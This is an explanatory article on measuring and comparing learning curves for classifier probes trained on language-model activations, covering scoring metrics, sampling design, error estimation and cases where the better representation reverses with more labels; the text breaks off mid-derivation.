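# Learning Curves and Pareto Curves for Comparing Probes Across Representations

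## What is a probe, and what does its learning curve plot?

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a machine-learning model to predict a labelled property of the model's input, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. The model's weights stay frozen while the probe learns. Neuroscientists used linear decoders of this kind on brain recordings before Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio applied them to artificial neural networks in 2016. Probes now also serve to monitor language models, which takes little extra compute because the models already produce the activations when they run.

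Anyone who trains a probe has to choose a language model, a layer, and whether to transform the activations before the probe receives them. A learning curve plots the probe's performance against the number of labelled examples used to train it. Drawing one curve for each option shows how the best choice depends on how many labels are available. A Pareto curve shows which option is best for a given amount of resources.

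### A probe for spam

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets, one of which labels text messages as spam or not spam. They used Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google with about nine billion parameters. Like other language models, it splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector. The researchers ran the model once on each message and kept the last token's activation vector at layer 20. They chose the last token because by then the model has processed the whole message.

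That vector is the representation of the message. Write it φ(x), where x is the message. The probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each coordinate of the vector by a weight, adds the products up and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$\hat p(\text{spam} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \varphi(x) + b)}}$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the offset b so that the probabilities agree with the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, describe this method, a logistic regression fitted to one layer's activations on a labelled dataset, as the baseline approach to monitoring activations. The probe is much smaller than the model; Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, count 3,584 weights in a last-token probe on a seven-billion-parameter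 model.

A representation is the vector that any fixed model or feature map assigns to an input. The same message has different representations in different layers of Gemma, in different language models, and in a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Comparing representations means keeping the messages, labels and fitting procedure the same and changing only φ.

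### Loss, accuracy and AUROC

Researchers score a probe on messages it was not trained on. Cross-entropy loss fits the mathematics best. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, averaged over the test messages. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. The loss on a message is 0 bits if the probe gave the correct label a probability of 1, 1 bit if it gave 0.5, and 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can raise the average a lot.

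Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of messages whose scores fall on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in many papers) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

Suppose the test set has three spam messages, to which the probe assigns spam probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two ordinary messages, to which it assigns 0.45 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies four of the five messages correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. The spam message has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one spam and one ordinary message, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The loss averages 0.63 bits per message.

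Each score has a chance level, the value that a probe gets if it has learned nothing about the property. When half of the messages are spam, chance is a loss of one bit, an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5. When only one message in ten is spam, a probe that never flags anything has an accuracy of 90%, and one that gives every message a 10% probability of being spam has a loss of 0.47 bits. The chance level of AUROC stays at 0.5, which makes it convenient for comparing datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues chose AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold. Their last-token probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on spam.

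AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly overconfident probe can have an excellent AUROC and a terrible loss. It also averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use in practice. For that reason, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) also reports the share of positives that the probe catches when the threshold allows one false alarm per hundred negatives.

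### From one score to a curve

All of these scores depend on how many labelled examples the probe had. Let n be that number, the training-set size. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, define the expected loss at n as

$$L(n) = \mathbb{E}_{D_n}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( -\log \hat p_{D_n}(y \mid x) \right)$$

Here D<sub>n</sub> is a random training set of n labelled examples, and p̂ is the probe fitted to it. The inner average, over new examples x with labels y, is the true test loss of that one probe. The outer average is over all the training sets of size n that could have been drawn. The learning curve plots L(n) against n. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review by Viering and Loog (2021), gives the same definition for any measure of loss. If AUROC replaces the loss, the curve normally rises instead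 of falling. Wu and Wei plot 1 − AUROC, which falls as the probe improves.

The outer average matters most when n is small. With four labels, one draw for a spam probe might contain two lottery scams and two notes about dinner, and the probe will then separate lotteries from dinner. Another draw might contain a fake bank alert and a real one, and the probe will learn something quite different. A single run at n = 4 mostly reflects which examples were drawn, so two representations with one run each can rank in either order by chance. Taking the expectation removes the effect of the particular draw and leaves a property of the representation, the fitting procedure and the task. Experimenters can't compute it exactly, so they average over a few random draws. Tyagi and Heimersheim used ten random seeds for most of their probes, and Wu and Wei used three.

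A learning curve therefore depends on both the representation and the probe. The same activations give one curve with logistic regression and a different one with a small neural network.

### Why the horizontal axis is logarithmic

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so going from 10 labels to 20 covers the same distance as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Kantamneni and colleagues used twenty training-set sizes between 2 and 1,024, each about 1.4 times the previous size, and Wu and Wei used ten between 32 and a million, each a little over three times the previous one.

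A linear axis would squeeze most of what matters against the left edge. In one of Wu and Wei's experiments, the probe had to tell true statements from false ones. They estimated how many labels it needed to get halfway from chance to its floor, the level the curve approaches as n grows without limit. The estimate was 240 labels on a language model with 72 billion parameters and 8,200 on one with half a billion. On a linear axis running to a million labels, that 34-fold difference would fill less than 1% of the width.

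The axis also changes what counts as levelling off. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, a 2026 paper on when a language-model agent should use an external tool, contains a small learning curve for probes on six models. These are the test AUROCs for three of them, from *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026):

| Labels | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
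| 90 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.823 |
| 225 | 0.926 | 0.929 | 0.885 |
| 450 | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.914 |
| 675 | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.920 |
| 900 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.927 |

The paper concludes that the marginal gain shrinks beyond half of the data. That is a fair summary of the gain per label, but it is much less clear for the gain per doubling. For Qwen3-14B, going from 225 to 450 labels added 0.008, and going from 450 to 900 added 0.020. Four of the paper's six models gained more from the second doubling than from the first. Differences of 0.01 may well be noise, but these figures show no sign that the curves for those four models had flattened by 900 labels.

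### A single score is one slice of the curve

Most probing results are a single number, the test performance of a probe trained on all the available labels. In a blog post on their paper, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) describe this as taking a vertical slice of the learning curve, which means fixing the number of training examples, n, and reading off the curve's height. That n is usually just the size of the dataset that happened to be available.

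In the table above, Qwen3-4B is ahead of Qwen3-14B at 90 labels and behind it at 900. Spam detection shows more clearly how the same comparison can look important at one n and pointless at another. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, this time with e-mails, and tested whether it helps to add many ordinary messages to a few examples of spam. Averaged over their five best probes, the advantage of training with 1,750 ordinary messages over training with equal numbers of each kind was 0.045 AUROC with 1 to 10 spam messages and 0.000 with 50 to 150. (Their axis counts only the spam. By the definition of n used here, the training sets with 1,750 ordinary messages all have an n above 1,750.) Similarly, the 0.999 that Kantamneni and colleagues found doesn't show on its own whether twenty labels would have done nearly as well.

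A horizontal slice shows how many labels are needed to reach a given performance. Qwen3-4B reaches an AUROC of 0.926 with 225 labels, while Llama-3.1-8B needs about 900, and the ratio between two such numbers is a label saving. The area under the curve, or between the curve and some target, summarizes performance across many training set sizes. As a rough guide, the curve lies further to the left if the representation lets the probe learn from less data, and ends lower if the representation holds more information about the label that the probe can extract.

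### Baselines

Beating chance is weak evidence about a representation, because a probe with enough labels can learn a good deal by itself. A control task replaces the probing task's labels with random ones, for instance by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found that a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's high score on real parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about the representation than the linear probe's.

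An untrained-model baseline is the same probe trained on a frozen model with random weights, so none of the probe's accuracy comes from the model's training. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that such a baseline was only 3 percentage points behind their best trained model on part-of-speech tagging when the probe had all the labelled data. With 1% of the data, the baseline was below every trained model.

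### Two other curves with similar names

Viering and Loog use "learning curve" for a plot of performance against training-set size. They call a plot of loss against optimisation steps, or against passes through the training data, a "training curve", though much of the neural-network literature calls that a learning curve too. A training curve follows a single fit on one training set, while each point on a learning curve comes from separate, completed fits. The distinction is easy to keep for logistic regression because people usually run the optimiser until it converges and ignore the individual steps.

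The second plot follows probe accuracy over the pretraining of the language model. For example, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) trains a nine-way logistic regression probe to pick out an "injected" sentence from the model's activations. It fits the probe separately on each of seven checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo 3, an open language model. As with any probe, the language model is frozen during each fit, but each successive checkpoint has had more pretraining, so the representation changes along the horizontal axis. On a learning curve, the representation stays the same and only the number of labels grows.

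## How is a probe's learning curve measured?

To measure a learning curve, a researcher trains the same kind of probe many times on random subsets of the labelled data, of various sizes, and scores them all on the same held-out examples. The language model only has to run over the data once, so training the extra probes takes little compute. Whitney and colleagues needed about a minute to train one probe at each of 20 subset sizes on images of handwritten digits. Several choices in this procedure can change which representation performs best.

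### Setting the test set aside

The researcher sets the test examples aside before drawing any training sets, and uses the same test examples for every training-set size and every representation. Otherwise, two points on the plot could differ just because one probe was tested on easier examples. Kantamneni and colleagues had at least 100 test examples per dataset, and 1,945 on average.

When labels are too scarce for this, Viering and Loog suggest drawing a random training set of the desired size, testing on the rest, and repeating. This uses every label, but the test set shrinks as the training set grows, and the repeats share test examples, so their scores are not independent.

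Filtering the test set changes what the learning curve measures. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the e-mails that the language model itself classified correctly when prompted, because they wanted to test whether a probe can find information the model has. If the representations come from different language models, this filter gives each model its own test set, unless the researcher keeps only the examples that all the models classify correctly.

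### Choosing the sizes

Log-spaced sizes follow the rule

$$n_k = n_0 \, r^k, \qquad r = \left(\frac{n_{\max}}{n_0}\right)^{1/(m-1)}$$

where m is the number of sizes. On the grid of 20 sizes from 2 to 1,024 that Kantamneni and colleagues used, r is 512 to the power 1/19, or about 1.39. Rounded to whole numbers, the sizes are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 14, 20, 28, 38, 53, 74, 103, 143, 198, 275, 382, 531, 737 and 1,024.

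Training one probe at each size uses 3,651 examples in total. Twenty evenly spaced sizes over the same range would use 10,260, or 2.8 times as many, and only one of them would be below 55. If fitting time is proportional to n, the small sizes in a log-spaced grid add little to the total, which cannot exceed r/(r − 1) times the fitting time at the largest size (about 3.6 times here), however far down the grid extends.

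Rounding makes the spacing between the smallest sizes uneven. The step from 2 to 3 is a factor of 1.5 and the step from 4 to 5 is a factor of 1.25, so the plot should use the rounded sizes as its horizontal positions. The second size, 2.8, becomes another 2 if a program drops the decimals instead of rounding, or if a researcher rounds to even numbers, which they might do to have equal numbers of each class. Doubling the size at each step avoids these problems because the ten sizes 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 need no rounding. They use 2,046 examples in total but give a coarser curve.

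### Drawing the training sets

Whitney and colleagues averaged over eight random draws per size for the digits and four for a larger part-of-speech task.

Every representation should get the same subsets. Suppose five draws at n = 10 give these AUROCs for two representations:

| Draw | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
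| 4 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviation | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.010 |

Results vary far more from draw to draw than between the two representations, but a lucky draw helps both. The 95% confidence interval for the mean paired difference runs from 0.018 to 0.042. If A and B had used separate draws with the same spread, the interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.17, which is too wide to show a difference. Plots often give each curve its own error bars, but when those bars overlap, readers need an interval on the paired difference to judge whether the difference is real.

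A researcher can use nested subsets, shuffling the data once per draw and taking the first 2 examples, then the first 3, and so on. Whitney and colleagues describe this method in their algorithm, but in their experiments they drew an independent subset at every size. Both methods have the same expected curve. Neighbouring points from nested subsets share most of their examples, so the gain from one size to the next is less noisy. However, a lucky choice of early examples can raise many neighbouring points while the curve still looks smooth. Independent subsets give a more jagged curve that reflects the noise fairly. They are better for fitting a formula to the points, because most fitting methods assume independent errors.

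If the pool has 1,024 labelled examples, two random subsets of 737 share about 530 of them, and all subsets of 1,024 are identical. The spread between draws therefore shrinks towards zero at the right-hand end of the curve, even though a new pool would give different results. A pool several times larger than the largest training set size n avoids most of this problem. Sampling with replacement doesn't, because 1,024 draws from the same pool contain only about 647 different examples.

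**Class balance.** A probe can't learn to distinguish two classes from a training subset that contains only one. Random draws from a balanced pool produce such a subset half the time at n = 2, one time in eight at n = 4, and almost never at n = 10. If only a tenth of the pool is positive, 35% of draws at n = 10 have no positive example. The usual remedy is to stratify, which means fixing the number of examples of each class in a subset. Viering and Loog note that this also reduces the variance of the curve.

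A stratified curve measures how well a probe performs when the researcher already has a balanced set of labels. If one message in a hundred is positive, finding ten positives requires labeling about a thousand random messages, and the researcher should report that number too. A probe trained on balanced data also overestimates the probability of a rare class, which worsens its loss but not its AUROC. For a class that makes up 10% of the test data, adding ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, to the probe's offset corrects for the difference in class proportions.

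### Fitting every probe the same way

Whitney and colleagues standardised every representation, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that differences in scale would not disrupt learning. Scale matters because of the penalty on large weights. If one representation's coordinates are ten times larger than another's, the probe can make the same predictions with weights ten times smaller, which reduces a penalty on squared weights by a factor of 100. Without standardising, the same penalty setting is therefore much weaker for the representation with larger coordinates.

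A tiny training set is a bad source for the mean and standard deviation used in standardising. With two examples, standardising turns every coordinate into +1 for one example and −1 for the other, unless the two values are equal. The probe then cannot distinguish a coordinate that differs enormously between the two examples from one that barely differs. It is better to compute both statistics on a larger unlabelled pool that excludes the test set.

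For probes trained by gradient descent, we must also decide how long to train. With batches of 16 examples and 200 passes through the data, a probe gets 200 updates at n = 10 and 7,400 at n = 590, so part of the difference between those two points may come from the longer training. Whitney and colleagues gave every size the same number of updates. This risks overfitting at small sizes, since 7,400 updates at n = 10 mean 7,400 passes over the same ten examples. Stopping early at the smaller sizes made no difference in their test on the digits, but that is one easy dataset. A penalised logistic regression avoids the problem because it has a single best solution, so the optimiser can run until it converges. The penalty is needed because a handful of examples in thousands of dimensions is almost always perfectly separable, and without a penalty the weights grow for as long as the optimiser runs.

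The best penalty strength depends on n. Viering and Loog warn that tuning once and using the result for all sizes gives a suboptimal curve, and they recommend tuning by cross-validation within each training set. A penalty tuned at n = 1,000 may be much too weak at n = 10. If this harms one representation more than the other, it can shift where their curves cross or create a crossing.

Kantamneni and colleagues retuned at every size. For logistic regression they tried ten strengths spanning ten orders of magnitude, and chose between them in a way that depended on n:

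| Labels | How they chose the setting |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Highest AUROC on the training examples themselves |
| 4 to 12 | Hold out two examples at a time, for every possible pair |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | Train on 80% and validate on 20% |

At n = 10 there are 45 pairs to hold out, so testing ten strengths requires 450 fits, while at n = 143 there is one split, so it requires ten. The number of fits is largest where each fit takes the least compute. At the top of the table, the choice of strength is nearly arbitrary, because nearly any probe ranks two or three training examples correctly. With exactly two examples and a penalty on squared weights, the strength changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction, so the test AUROC is the same for all ten values. The changes of method at 12 and 128 labels could also leave small kinks in a curve,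 which a reader might mistake for a property of the representation.

### Which labels count

The training-set size n includes the labels used for tuning, because someone has to supply those too. In an 80/20 split at n = 143, the researcher fits the probe on about 114 labels and uses the other 29 to choose its settings. The researcher can then refit the probe on all 143.

Published curves don't always count this way. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, plotted curves from 10 to 590 synthetic conversations written by language models, for probes that monitor three properties of a conversation. For each property, Checkervarty used a separate development set, ranging from 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations, to decide when to stop training. The horizontal axis suits the paper's question of how much synthetic data to generate.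 But for the property with the largest development set, the point at 10 depends on 1,918 labels, so it doesn't show that ten labels are enough to build that probe from scratch.

Tyagi and Heimersheim instead fixed all settings in advance for their main results, reasoning that someone with only a handful of positive examples needs to train on all of them. Fixed settings use no labels, as long as nobody chose them by looking at the same data. But they may suit one representation better than another, so it helps to show a tuned curve as well.

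Choosing the layer can also use labels. If a researcher compares all the layers on the full dataset and then draws a learning curve for the best one, even the point at n = 2 benefits from the full dataset. Test labels can leak in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a slight leakage of this kind, since they used test scores from their standard experiments to choose which sparse autoencoders to use in their other experiments.

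Unlabelled data should be counted separately from labels. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most, needs no labels, and neither does training a sparse autoencoder. But PCA can find at most nine directions from ten examples, and hundreds from 10,000 unlabelled messages. If a probe uses the larger PCA and is then trained on ten labelled examples, a fair description of its data would be "10 labels and 10,000 unlabelled messages".

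A researcher who uses the class labels to select features has to repeat the selection within each training subset. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, kept the sparse-autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples. Selecting features this way once on the full dataset and then subsampling gives the smallest training sets information from all of the labels.

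### Two sources of error

A measured point on the curve is uncertain because the test set is finite and because the score depends on which training sets the researcher happened to draw. If a probe has accuracy a on m independent test examples, the standard error from the test set is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{test}} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}$$

An accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 test examples and 0.7 points with 1,945. The standard error of the mean loss is the standard deviation of the per-example losses divided by √m, where m is the number of test examples. For AUROC, the simplest method is the bootstrap, which resamples the test examples with replacement about a thousand times and measures how much the score varies.

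Averaging over K draws leaves an uncertainty of roughly

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_n^2}{K} + \text{SE}_{\text{test}}^2$$

where σ<sub>n</sub> is the standard deviation between training draws at size n. Suppose that at n = 10 the accuracy is 80% and varies by 10 points between draws. With eight draws and 1,945 test examples, the training draws contribute a standard error of 3.5 points and the test set 0.9. At n = 1,024, with an accuracy of 95% that varies by half a point, the draws contribute 0.2 points and the test set 0.5. More draws would help in the first case and more test examples in the second.

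The number of draws therefore doesn't have to be the same at every size. On the grid from 2 to 1,024, the eleven smallest sizes add up to 184 examples. Using 50 draws instead of 8 at those sizes would raise the total number of training examples by only about a quarter and cut their standard error from the draws by a factor of 2.5.

Checkervarty calls a curve saturated when no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 AUROC. With eight draws per size, the gain between neighbouring sizes has a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01, about as large as the threshold. Checkervarty notes that the measured saturation point can therefore shift by a whole step of the grid. The same noise can make a curve dip as n grows, though some dips are real.

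Error bars mean different things in different papers. Checkervarty's show the standard deviation between draws, which measures how much a probe's result depends on the particular training set drawn and doesn't shrink as the number of draws increases. The standard error measures how precisely the experimenter has estimated the average. Tyagi and Heimersheim reshuffled the division into training and test data for each seed, so the spread between their seeds combines variation from the training data with variation from the test data. If 95% intervals for the difference between two representations are computed at 20 training-set sizes, an average of one will exclude zero even if the representations are equally good, so an isolated gap between two curves is weak evidence that one representation is better.

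### Tokens from one document are not independent

Some probes label every token, so a hundred documents of 200 tokens each provide 20,000 labelled examples. These contain much less information than 20,000 examples from separate documents, because neighbouring tokens share a topic, an author and most of their context, so their activations are correlated. If all the tokens in a document also share one label, such as "deceptive", the probe effectively has only a hundred labelled cases.

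A common approximation for the effective number of examples is

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (c-1)\rho}$$

where c is the number of tokens per document and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two tokens from the same document. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 20,000 tokens are worth about 960 independent ones. The standard error is then 4.6 times larger than the simple formula suggests.

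A worse problem arises if tokens from one document end up in both the training set and the test set, because the probe can then score well by recognising the document. To prevent this, researchers should split and subsample whole documents. They should also report the number of documents alongside the number of tokens. Matched examples should likewise stay on the same side of the split. Several of Checkervarty's test sets contain such examples, pairing one prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply.

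### How many examples does it take to tell two probes apart?

Probing datasets range from a few hundred to more than 100,000 examples, and these sizes are mostly chosen without any calculation. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for calculating the size. A researcher first runs a small pilot study on the two setups being compared, such as the same task and probe on two representations, and measures the gap between their accuracies. A bound from learning theory then gives the number of training examples at which each accuracy is very likely to be within half that gap of the best its probe could achieve. With that many examples, the ranking of the two setups should be reliable. In their experiments, the validation and test sets were each a quarter of the size of the training set.

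With a gap of d, their formula is

$$N_{\text{train}} = \frac{8 \ln(2|F|/\delta)}{d^2}$$

Here |F| is the number of different probes that the weights can express, and δ is the allowed chance of failure, which they set to one in a hundred million. Their value for |F| is wrong because they multiply the 2<sup>32</sup> possible values of each 32-bit weight by the number of weights. Each weight can vary independently, so the correct count for 769 weights is 2<sup>32</sup> to the power 769. With this count, the formula gives about eight million training examples for a gap of 13 percentage points, instead of 22,000. The corrected bound is valid but useless for planning, which is often true of worst-case bounds.

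Zhu and colleagues' simulations don't depend on this bound and are more informative. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the test examples that exactly one of the two probes gets right. If probe A alone is right on b examples and probe B alone on c, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. They repeatedly sampled from the test data, over five random seeds, and measured the statistical power, which is the share of samples in which the test detected the difference. The usual target is 80%.

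The tasks were to identify the tense of a sentence and to detect whether two neighbouring words had switched places. The representations came from BERT, an early language model, from a copy of BERT that they had damaged by training it on scrambled text, and from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector. These are three of their comparisons, with the gaps they measured at five dataset sizes:

| Comparison | Gap in accuracy | Test examples for 80% power | Training examples recommended by the uncorrected bound |
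|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT, switched words | 9 to 15 points | 256 | 17,000 to 50,000 |
| BERT and GloVe, tense | 1 to 5 points | 4,096 | 158,000 to 4.6 million |
| Logistic regression and a small neural network on BERT, switched words | 1 to 2 points | More than 16,384 | 0.8 to 7.8 million |

In the last comparison, there may be no difference. Zhu and colleagues call such a comparison "collapsed" and suggest repeating the pilot, or rotating the test set through six folds of the data, before collecting more. Pilot results can also be unstable. In the middle row, the measured gap was 4.9 points with 256 test examples and 0.9 points with 4,096. Because the formula squares the gap, the recommendation rose by a factor of 29.

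The simulations increased the training and test sets together, so they can't separate the effects of training set size and test set size. In them, 256 test examples were enough in a setting with 1,024 training examples. McNemar's test also compares two particular fitted probes, so it doesn't show whether their ranking would hold with a new training set, which is the larger worry at small n.

For the test set alone, a standard approximation is more practical than the bound. To detect a gap of d with 80% power at the 5% level, McNemar's test needs about

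$$m \approx \frac{7.8\, q}{d^2}$$

test examples, where q is the share of examples that exactly one of the two probes gets right. If the probes differ in this way on 10% of examples and the gap is 2 points, about 2,000 test examples are enough. A gap of 1 point would take about 8,000.

### A procedure

1. Run each language model once over all the documents and save the activations. Set aside whole documents for testing, about 2,000 if the gaps of interest are around 2 points.
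2. Use the sizes 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to about a quarter of the remaining pool. Add sizes in between where two curves come close.
3. At each size, draw 50 stratified subsets of documents if n is below 64, and at least 8 otherwise. Save the list of documents in each subset and reuse it for every representation.
4. Standardise each representation with statistics from the unlabelled training pool.
5. Inside each subset, choose the penalty for a logistic regression by cross-validation over the same range for every representation, then refit on all n labels. Below about 8 labels, use a fixed penalty chosen on a different task.
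6. Score each probe on the full test set and save its prediction for every test example.
7. At each size, average the scores for each representation and the paired differences between representations. For the interval on a difference, resample the training draws and the test documents together 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results.
8. Plot the curves on a logarithmic axis with the paired differences underneath. State the number of draws, the meaning of the error bars, the class proportions, and any labelled or unlabelled data that n leaves out.

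## Why can the better representation change with the amount of training data?

Compressing an image of a digit to eight numbers leaves a probe with little to learn, but it throws away detail. The raw pixels keep all the detail, so a probe trained on them has to learn which of it matters. A probe trained on the eight numbers may therefore do better than one trained on the pixels when there are a few dozen labels, but worse when there are tens of thousands.

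### Reversals on digits and parts of speech

Whitney and colleagues ran this comparison on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They trained probes on three representations:

- eight numbers from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to squeeze an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it, which they had trained on MNIST images without labels
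- the 784 raw pixels
- 784 numbers from the last hidden layer of a small network that they had trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles

Each probe was a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units. The losses below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A probe that assigns equal probability to all ten digits has a loss of 2.30 nats.

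| Labels | VAE | CIFAR features | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.54 |
| 31,936 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The VAE has the lowest loss at 60 labels and the highest at 31,936, so its curve crosses both of the others between those sizes. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a typical probability of 50% for the correct digit, and a loss of 0.13 corresponds to 88%. The CIFAR features have a lower loss than the pixels at both sizes, although both representations have 784 coordinates, so the number of coordinates can't be the only thing that affects the loss.

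The VAE also had the advantage of having learned its eight-number representation from unlabelled digits, which n does not count, while the CIFAR network had trained only on photographs.

In the second experiment, the probe predicted each word's part of speech from representations in ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo's layer 0 represents each word by itself, and layers 1 and 2 also use the rest of the sentence.

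| Labelled words | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 474,838 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Layers 0 and 2 swap places between the two training sizes, but layer 1 has the lowest loss at both. At 461 words, it leads layer 0 by 0.01 over four random draws, which doesn't show that it is better. Whitney and colleagues write that the choice of representation depends on the size of the dataset in both experiments. If we choose by lowest loss, that is true of the digits but not of ELMo, where the best layer changes only if we choose by codelength (a measure based on the area under the curve).

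### Trained and untrained encoders

Zhang and Bowman found a related effect in 2018. They compared LSTMs, networks that update a hidden state as they read a sentence word by word. Some were trained as language models, some were trained as autoencoders that reproduce their input sentence, and some were untrained. For each word, a probe with one hidden layer predicted either the part of speech (45 possible tags) or a "supertag" describing the word's role in the sentence (1,327 possible tags).

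These are the accuracies for the first LSTM layer. The language model and the autoencoder were both trained on 63 million sentences. The last column shows the accuracy of giving each word the tag it most often has in the probe's training labels.

| Task and share of labels | Language model | Autoencoder | Untrained | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 96.7% | 91.8% | 93.7% | 89.9% |
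| Part of speech, 1% | 94.8% | 80.1% | 74.5% | 81.8% |
| Supertag, 100% | 93.0% | 83.2% | 85.4% | 71.6% |
| Supertag, 1% | 83.9% | 66.8% | 60.9% | 62.3% |

With all the labels, the language model leads the untrained network by 3 points on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. The lead grows to 5.5 and 13 points with 10% of the labels, and to 20 and 23 points with 1%. The language model is always ahead, but a researcher who looked only at the results with all the labels could easily conclude that training had added very little. The order does change for the autoencoder, which is 2 points behind the untrained network on both tasks with all the labels but about 6 points ahead with 1%.

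Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes on the untrained network were memorising. A random LSTM still mixes the neighbouring words into its hidden state, so a probe with enough labels could learn which tag goes with which combination of words. To test this, they trained probes to name a word some distance away in the sentence, choosing from about a thousand fairly common words. Probes on the untrained network did better than those on every trained one. The untrained network keeps the identity of the neighbouring words but doesn't group them by grammatical role, so a tagging probe has to learn the grouping from labels. With 1% of the labels, that probe does worse than looking up each word's most frequent tag.

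Newer models have replaced ELMo and these LSTMs, so the sizes of the gaps are no guide to current language models. But the results show that rankings can reverse on real data.

### The parity example

Whitney and colleagues also constructed an artificial case in which the reason for the reversal is easy to see. Each input x is a string of d random bits. A fixed secret string s, also of d bits, picks out some of the positions, and the label y is 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd:

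$$y = \langle x, s \rangle \bmod 2$$

For example, if s is 1011 and x is 1101, positions 1, 3 and 4 count. In x, those positions contain 1, 0 and 1, so there are two ones and the label is 0.

One representation of x is a single bit z, a noisy copy of the label y that is wrong with probability α < 1/2. The other is the full string of raw bits.

With the noisy copy, the best rule is to guess that y equals z. That rule is right with probability 1 − α, and a probe needs only a few labels to find it. Labels beyond that don't help, because z contains no other information about y.

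With the raw bits, each labelled example gives one equation in the d unknown bits of s. A probe that solves these equations by Gaussian elimination modulo 2 recovers s as soon as it has d independent equations, and from then on it makes no mistakes. Before that, it can work out the label of a new string only if that string is a sum modulo 2 of training strings. If k independent equations are still missing, this happens with probability 2<sup>−k</sup>. Otherwise, the probe has to guess at random.

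Suppose d = 100 and α = 0.1. The noisy copy gives 90% accuracy at every n. With 90 labels, the probe on the raw bits is still missing about ten equations, and its accuracy is 50.05%. With 101 labels it averages 89%, and with 102 it averages 94%, so the crossing point is 102. By 110 labels, the probability that any equation is missing is about one in a thousand.

A researcher with 50 labels would conclude that the raw bits contain no information about the label, when they determine it completely. Whether the learning curves cross also depends on the probe. If s picks out two or more positions, each bit is uncorrelated with y, so logistic regression on the raw bits would never get below the chance loss of one bit, however many labels it was trained on. For that probe, the noisy copy is the better representation at every n.

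### Calculating a crossing point

Parity is an extreme case because accuracy jumps from chance to perfect over a few additional labels. For an ordinary probe that improves smoothly, a standard statistical approximation roughly estimates where the two learning curves cross.

Assume that the probe has d weights and is well specified, which means that some setting θ\* of the weights gives exactly the right probabilities. Fitting it by maximum likelihood to n examples gives weights θ̂, which scatter around θ\*. When n is large, their covariance is F<sup>−1</sup>/n, where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely a single example determines the weights. The same matrix describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from θ\*:

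$$L(\hat\theta) - L(\theta^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top F\,(\hat\theta - \theta^*)$$

Averaging over training sets replaces the product of the two deviations with their covariance, and F cancels:

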